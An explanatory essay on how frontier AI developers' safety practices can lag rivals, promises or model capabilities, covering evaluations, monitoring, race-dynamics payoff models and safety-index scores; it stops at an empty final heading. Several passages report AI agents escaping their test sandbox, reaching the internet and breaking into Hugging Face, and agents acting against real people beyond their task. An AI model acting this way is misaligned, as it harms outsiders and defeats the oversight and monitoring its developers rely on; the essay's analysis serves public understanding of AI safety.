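# How an AI developer's safety practices can fall behind its rivals', and what its staff can do

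## What it means for safety practices to fall behind

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Definitions of "near" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, includes systems no more than a year behind the best. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral in Europe, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China.

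These companies sell to many of the same customers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and raise money from investors who compare them. They also release new models quickly. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Ten weeks later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor that was better at coding, cheaper to use and up to 30% faster. A developer that pauses for more safety work while its rivals keep up that pace risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat, as Axios put it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

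### What safety practices consist of

A developer's safety practices are what it does to find and limit the harm its models could cause: testing, safeguards, monitoring, security, staffing and disclosure.

Developers test a model for a dangerous ability by giving it tasks that require that ability, so a high score is a sign that the model may be dangerous. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The company explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the model was capable of.

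The company's response to the score depends on its safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. An OpenAI model crossed one in September 2026. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first.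 It strengthened its protections against harmful hacking and released the model.

Restricting access is a common safeguard. For example, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Claude Mythos. In the June 2026 version of Fable, Anthropic sent some requests to a weaker model.

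Monitoring means watching a model while it works. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews the first model's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. Models need monitoring during tests as much as in use. In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had monitors but was not running them on those tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

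The public learns about most of this from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. The card for Mythos 5, for instance, describes an automated assessment of misbehaviour such as deception or helping a user with misuse. Anthropic found little misbehaviour, a level similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. A developer may also bring in an external evaluator, such as the AI Security Institute or the research nonprofit METR, to test its models or review its practices.

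### Behind what?

A developer's safety practices can fall behind those of its rivals, its own promises, or the capabilities of its own models. People who accuse a developer of falling behind often don't say which they mean, and the evidence for each is different.

Comparison with rivals is the easiest to make, since published ratings already rank the companies, but it is the least informative about danger. A company can come first without scoring well, as Anthropic did when it led the Future of Life Institute's July ranking with a C+. A company can also fall in a ranking without changing anything, because others improved.

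A developer's promises give a firmer standard, because the developer wrote them. It can fail that standard by breaking a commitment, or by rewriting the commitment until there is little left to break. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Anthropic describes its position differently. A spokesperson told the Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". That expresses willingness, but an outsider would struggle to say what would count as breaking it. Some frameworks are even harder to check because they include a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones.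 Judging developers by their promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since a company that promised very little can easily keep its word.

A developer's practices can also fall further behind what its own models can do, even while those practices improve. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now appeared during development, before any release. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators were short of time and computing power just as models were becoming harder to measure. Evaluators have also had accidents. During one of the institute's hacking tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest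 tests, then tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, as it described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

This last gap matters most for safety, because the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and safeguards, regardless of what rivals do. It is also the hardest to measure, and ranking companies against each other won't reveal it if they all slip at once.

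An invented company, Tern, shows how the measures can give different results. In January Tern's safety tests produce 2,000 records of its model at work, and each record takes an hour to read. Tern's ten reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, read them all in five weeks. Tern's closest rival runs the same tests but has five reviewers, who read half of its records in that time.

By December both companies' models work on much longer tasks, and each record takes ten hours to read. Tern has doubled its team to twenty. That gives it 4,000 hours of reading time, enough for 400 of the 2,000 records, or a fifth. The rival still has five reviewers, who now have time to read only 100 records, or a twentieth.

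Tern's staff leave four in five records unread, and the model that produced them can do more damage than January's could. This is true even though Tern used to read twice as much as its rival and now reads four times as much. If Tern promised in its framework only to review "a sample" of records, it has also kept its promise.

### Who can see it

Outsiders would see very little of Tern's problem. Tern might truthfully state in its system card that staff reviewed records from the tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. They add that this information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They don't attribute all of these omissions to bad faith, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and a full description of a safeguard could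 help people get around it.

External evaluators get more access than the public, but largely on the developer's terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that confidentiality agreements have covered tests before release, that evaluators have needed approval to publish that work, and that OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system card. Governments are not always in a stronger position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Access can be fairly generous when a company wants it to be. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, were allowed onto OpenAI's premises, though only for six days and only after the Hugging Face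 break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions.

Lawmakers have started to make developers' safety practices more visible. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the idea as generating evidence that later policy can draw on.

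Employees are in a much better position to judge, because they can know how many people work on a test and whether the deadline moved, and some of them work with models the public has never seen. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources disagreed about whether the problem is fixable, and because they are unnamed, a reader can't tell how many of them work at the companies or how close they are to the tests. In reply, OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic cited delays it had accepted in training a recent model in order to improve security.

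Even so, an employee sees only part of the company. In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a team inside OpenAI noticed an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that when the agents' activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Someone on the May team could reasonably have assumed that the people in charge already knew. Conversely, an engineer who finds an alarming result may not know that another team fixed the cause last week.

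### What an employee can do about it

Suppose a reviewer at Tern notices all those unread records and worries about them. The reviewer could respond in several ways, which people tend to confuse with one another.

The reviewer can raise the concern internally by telling a manager or using the company's reporting channel, which is sometimes anonymous. Raising a concern is often ordinary work, such as asking for ten more reviewers.

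Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's employer to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it, so it overlaps with raising a concern. If Tern's system card claimed that staff had read every record, the reviewer would be whistleblowing by telling the board or a regulator that this was false. The law protects only some of these reports. The Future of Life Institute evidently counts the handling of such reports as a safety practice, since its survey of developers has sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies and six on external testing before release.

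Leaking is passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, usually anonymously and to a journalist. A leaker may have the same motive as a whistleblower. But a journalist can publicise Tern's reading figures and cannot make Tern hire anyone.

In open dissent, an employee disagrees publicly under their own name, without having to reveal anything confidential. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies did this when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. That makes the petition a slightly unusual example of dissent, because signing a statement your employer helped draft is much safer than signing one it opposes.

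Finally, the reviewer can resign, quietly or publicly. Some AI employees have resigned publicly over safety, as the Utah news outlet KSL reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*. A reviewer who resigns no longer has to compromise every day, but also loses access to the test records.

Before choosing, it would help the reviewer to understand how competition affects a safety team's budget and timetable, at least to tell a deliberate cut from a team that hasn't grown as fast as its work. The next task is to judge Tern separately against its rivals, its promises and its models, because the result affects who could fix a shortfall. A regulator may take an interest in a broken written commitment, but trailing a rival usually breaks no rule. If a company leads its rival and has kept its promises, as Tern has, an outside authority may have nothing to enforce, and the people best placed to fix the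 problem probably work at the company.

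## How competition changes what a developer spends on safety

Tern could end up with too few reviewers even if everyone in charge wants careful testing. Testing takes staff, computing power and weeks of time that Tern could instead use to launch its next model before its rival does. The closer the rival is, the more likely a week of testing is to let it launch first. Researchers have been building formal models of such races since at least 2013. These models are crude and don't predict what a particular company will do, but they help researchers work out when a developer benefits from cutting safety work and what would have to change for that to stop.

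### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

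Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and capabilities fall evenly between 0 and μ. A team considers trimming its safety by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which among n similar teams happens one time in n. In that case the chance of disaster goes up by ε. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost:

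s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Adding teams therefore reduces safety. With five teams instead of two, a team suffers the consequences of its own carelessness a fifth of the time instead of half, while a little extra speed improves its odds of winning as much as before.

Knowledge of capabilities makes things worse too. Take μ = 2 and e = 1, so that dropping every precaution gains a team one point and the luckiest team starts two points ahead of the unluckiest. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

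| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In a model of two competing AI teams, both take every precaution when neither knows anything about its own or its rival's capability, because cutting corners gains too little on average. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions until it would only just beat a runner-up that took none. A leader who is 0.3 points ahead settles on a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The lead is small enough to cause some cutting in three out of four cases. Large leads in the remaining cases don't make up for this, because a leader can't take more than full precautions.

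However, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

The percentages are not forecasts, and they are inflated by the assumption, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero. At e = 1, this means a team is no worse off after a catastrophe than after losing to a rival, though few people who expected to live through the catastrophe would consider the two equally bad.

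### Two labs, worked through

A smaller example makes it easier to vary the size of the loss. Two labs each decide whether to test a model fully or skip the tests, and the winner gets 100. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it wins 80% of the time. The risk of an accident is 2% if the winner tested and 10% if it skipped the tests. Each lab loses L if there is an accident, whichever lab caused it.

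When only one lab skips, the accident risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%, or 8.4%. At L = 150 the lone skipper can expect 80 − 0.084 × 150 = 67.4, and the lone tester 20 − 12.6 = 7.4. These are the expected payoffs for one lab:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 47 | 7.4 |
| **Lab skips** | 67.4 | 35 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by skipping the safety work, whether or not the other does. Both therefore skip it and get 35 each, when they could have had 47 each by doing it.

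Testing becomes the better choice when L is large enough. Against a rival that tests, skipping tests adds 30 to a lab's expected winnings and 6.4 percentage points to the accident risk, so testing is better when 0.064 × L is more than 30, or L is above about 469. Against a rival that skips tests, skipping them also adds 30 but only 1.6 percentage points of risk, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Testing is then better only when L is above 1,875.

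When L is below 469, a lab does better by skipping tests whatever its rival does. Labs can't rely on each other's promises to test, because each would gain by breaking its own. Something outside the race, such as a regulator's penalty for skipping, has to change the payoffs. At L = 150, a penalty above 20.4 makes a lab willing to test if its rival does, and a penalty above 27.6 makes it test whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only half of the labs that skip, it must double both figures.

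Such a rule would leave each lab 12 points better off. That may help explain why some executives race hard while asking for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's school of public policy and co-author of a model of these races, similarly said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common constraints because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace.

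**When L is between 469 and 1,875**, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At L = 600, a lab facing a tester gets 38 by testing and 29.6 by skipping. Facing a skipper, it gets −30.4 by testing and −10 by skipping. So whether both test or both skip, neither lab gains by changing alone. A lab will prefer testing only if it is at least about 71% sure that its rival will test. Both labs could choose to test without a fine if each had good evidence of what the other was doing, for example from an inspector both trust.

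**Above 1,875**, each lab tests out of self-interest, even if it's sure that its rival won't.

Nobody knows which range real developers are in, and executives at the same company may disagree about it, since L depends on whether they expect an accident to ruin the company or just give it a bad month. But the ranges can help check what a manager says. "We'd test more if our rival did" is a claim about the middle range, and evidence about the rival could settle it. "We can't afford to test more, whatever anyone else does" describes the range below 469, where that evidence would change nothing.

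### What labs know about each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found three similar ranges in a more realistic race. Their two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. What happens depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

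(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the top development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces that profit. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race and can't sustain an agreement to stay level with safety research. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing isn't stable. Between the two, both racing and restraint are stable. Faster safety research favours restraint because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it.

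In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while, against a rival that never slows, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That small difference is enough to keep it racing, even though both firms would earn more if they held back together.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm with a hidden internal AI model can race for months before its rival notices, and by then it has a lasting lead. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance of capabilities was safest.

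The two models differ in what a lab can do with knowledge of a rival's capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and have no agreement to protect, so learning a rival's capability only tells the leader how much safety it can give up. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other over time. If they have agreed on a pace, knowing each other's capabilities helps because an AI system that is ahead of schedule is evidence that a firm broke the agreement.

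In practice, the two kinds of information often come together. A system card with a high score on a hacking test shows rivals that the developer ran the test, but also how good its model is. An outside inspector could separate them by confirming that a company ran its tests while keeping the scores private. This is one advantage of embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed them for every frontier developer and called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

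Fudenberg and Koh describe a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe of a race to deploy a risky technology, in which waiting allows more learning. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discussed the role of cooperation in responsible AI development without using a formal model. Later researchers cite their work for the worry that a climate of racing can itself undermine cooperation.

### More labs, and one lab that slows down

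In Bueno de Mesquita's own model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found a critical number of firms above which they all keep racing even though they expect the prize to do them more harm than good. They keep racing because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning.

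*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) had found a related result. In its model of the race, adding teams makes it more likely that at least one ignores safety, and that team then wins. Regulation is therefore needed under a wider range of conditions when more teams compete.

These models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down as well. Gan (2026) is less hopeful. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, he models three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race, and 69 months if a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make models more capable. If only one lab adopts that limit, its rivals slow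 down, but by less than they would under the common rule.

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then fitted the labs' sensitivity to competition so that they would choose that speed. The model therefore can't predict how fast real labs will go, but it can be used to compare policies. Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. If the labs are free to race but must each devote 25% of their computing power to safety, up from 5%, it falls only to 53.6%. If that is roughly right, a developer could increase its safety budget fivefold and still leave most of the danger in place, because speed matters more than the budget.

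This is also Gan's complaint about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. In the example of the two labs, they would help most when each lab is willing to test if it can be sure the other will too.

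He also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead by rushing. In practice, labs publish late or keep research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### How competition can raise standards

So far, testing has put every lab that does it at a disadvantage. Customers, regulators and job applicants can change that. At L = 150, if buyers rewarded a lab for testing by giving it extra business worth more than 20.4, this would have the same effect as a penalty of 20.4 for skipping tests, without requiring a law.

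Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a "Race to the Top" can counteract the race to the bottom. His main example is hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and that rivals can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them.

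This account comes from an executive with an interest in it and includes no figures. The mechanism is still plausible, since frontier developers compete for few researchers, many of whom care about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries slightly that other companies may get a false idea of what recruits want, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for.

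*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a formal argument that customers can also give a developer a reason to invest in safety. In its model, businesses build on a developer's AI and bear some of the costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally makes the developer invest more. The paper then compares ways a regulator could raise safety investment further. Audits and fines do this without public money, but they cut profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but require funding.

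The spread of safety frameworks is the best available test of the race to the top. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's against bioweapon requests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies now have frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

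That influence is real, but it's hard to say how much of it came from competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks quickly with no law requiring it, which fits Amodei's account. Many other companies published theirs after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, when governments were asking for them, so political pressure could explain those frameworks just as well. A framework is also easy to copy, at least until a model reaches one of its thresholds. Imitation can also weaken frameworks. When Anthropic loosened its own, one executive pointed to competitors "blazing ahead" in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

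Competition is likely to improve the visible parts of safety work more than the rest, because customers and recruits can only reward what they can see. They can see whether a company has a safety framework, but not that Tern's reviewers read only a fifth of the records. An employee therefore shouldn't assume that a company with an excellent framework also has a well-staffed testing team.

### The argument for staying at the front

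Anthropic's strategy also depends on the claim that other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not a careful developer does. On this view, a careful developer with a leading model can show that precautions are affordable and lead others to adopt them, so it should stay at or near the front even though its presence speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledges the tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead accelerates the field. He still thinks Anthropic has made the world safer than it would otherwise have been.

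Suppose one of the two labs always tests, even at L = 150, while its rival skips testing. The accident risk is then 8.4%. If the careful lab left and another lab that skips testing took its place, the risk would be 10%, so the careful lab lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points by staying. The benefit is modest because a lab that tests wins only one race in five against a rival that doesn't.

Now suppose that nobody would replace the careful lab if it left. The remaining lab would have no rival, so skipping tests would increase its accident risk without improving its chance of winning. It would therefore test, and the risk would be 2%. By staying, the careful lab would raise the risk from 2% to 8.4%.

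The argument therefore depends heavily on who else would be racing. By 2026, there were at least nine companies important enough to grade, three of them in China, so one departure would hardly end the race. The case for entering was harder to make when there were fewer companies, and some of today's companies may have entered because earlier entrants drew them in. The two-lab example also leaves out influence on rivals. If a careful lab's conduct persuades its rival to test, the risk drops to 2% with both still in the race, which is the outcome Amodei hopes for.

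The obvious objection is that every developer can believe it's more careful than the company that would replace it, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A careful company and a merely ambitious one could both use this argument to justify staying at the front, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart.

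Outsiders learn more from what a company gives up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei called the delay substantial given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and by that measure it is. It is also evidence against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and announced it itself. OpenAI has also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping.

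Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can influence others without leading, though less powerfully. If so, the argument for influencing others supports being close enough to the front for them to take notice, and a company could give up some of its lead to improve safety without losing most of its influence.

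The argument for keeping a careful developer at the front also gets weaker each time a company uses it to justify cutting safety work. It depends on the developer being more careful than its rivals, which is no longer true if the developer skips tests to keep its position. A company that relies on the argument should be able to say in advance how much of its lead it would give up, and for what. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't give a test for deciding that.

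### Where the models fail

Most of these models treat the race as a single contest, but developers release new AI systems every few months, so a lab that skips testing in one round can lose its rival's cooperation in later ones. Suppose the two labs at L = 150 agree to test, and each will skip testing for ever if the other skips once. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 20.4 in that round and loses 12 in every round after it. Testing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always at least 63%, even though skipping is better in a single race. The agreement still requires each lab to be able to see whether the other tested.

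A lab that expects the next round of competition to decide everything has little reason to protect its reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests assuming that labs do expect this, and that they see winning the race to AGI as close to deciding humanity's fate.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of Han and co-authors' model in which teams choose between safe and unsafe work at every step and earn money along the way in proportion to their speed. If a disaster strikes, the teams that took risks lose all their benefits.

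Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. Players moved forward one step with a safe choice and one and a half steps with an unsafe one. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

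Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor was the opponent's behavior. An unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that the other player would make one next. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Playing a short game for modest stakes is also very different from running a company. Still, the result fits the middle range of the two-lab example, where people skip because they think the other side is skipping.

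Another weakness is the assumption that safety work only slows a developer down. A test that catches a model deleting a customer's files also makes the product better. Suppose testing improves the model so much that a developer that skips it while its rival tests wins 55% of the time instead of 80%. At L = 150, testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that safety spending across the industry is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should lead developers to fund much of it. The exception is research into rare catastrophes, which its author argues frontier companies neglect. Customers may never notice that research, and it is probably the part of a safety team's work most exposed to cuts.

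Companies could share the cost of safety research by doing it jointly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes this as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, and quotes the concern in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If several companies fund a project together, none of them falls behind the others by paying for it.

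Finally, an accident may fall mainly on people outside the industry. In the two-lab example, L covers only a lab's own losses. Suppose each lab loses 150 in an accident and everyone else loses 10,000. When both labs skip testing, the expected harm to outsiders rises from 200 to 1,000, and neither lab takes any of it into account when deciding. Even Gan's common rule leaves out such losses, since it serves the labs' joint interest and not the public's. Liability law could add some of this harm to L by making developers pay for it. In this example, testing becomes the best choice in every case once each lab stands to lose more than 1,875. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit will always be too small for the largest accidents.

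## Comparing developers' safety ratings over time

Outsiders can partly check a developer's claim that it would test more if its rivals did, because several organisations publish ratings of companies' safety practices. Some have done so more than once, so outsiders can also look for companies that have slipped. But the scores can be misleading, because a company can lose a letter grade over a difference smaller than one reviewer could make by changing their mind, and it can gain marks by answering a questionnaire.

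### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. It hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will put pressure on companies' reputations and so offset the commercial pressure to cut corners. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
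| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
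| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behaviour, incident reporting, positions on AI laws |

The Institute's staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that they send to the companies. A volunteer panel, mostly professors, reads the evidence and gives each company a letter grade in each domain. The reviewers grade against fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, and some don't grade every domain.

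The Institute then turns the letters into numbers. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Each domain counts equally, so the four governance indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

### Four editions

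The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies, and the latest covers nine. Z.ai appears in the first two editions under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
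| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D−) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

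Letter grades can be a misleading guide to how much a score changed. A C+ requires at least 2.3 points, and OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 when its score fell by 0.03. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, but its grade stayed at C. The Institute's 2026 report is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, giving a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

A change of 0.03 is also too small to mean much. If one of four reviewers grades a company a full letter lower in one domain than last time, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, more than OpenAI lost. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

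Large changes aren't always informative either. Five of the six original companies improved between the first and second editions, including OpenAI, whose score rose by 0.78. OpenAI may have earned some of that increase. The Future of Life Institute's July *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, though it did so after media reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. But the Institute had also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and two of the seven reviewers had left and one had joined, so the scores alone don't show how much of the 0.78 came from changes at OpenAI.

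DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the company got an F for safety frameworks every time. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited DeepSeek with contributing to safety standards and noted that its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. That could explain part of the rise but hardly the fall. Reviewers also don't always agree on how to judge a company that discloses little. In 2026 some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

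### What changed in July 2026

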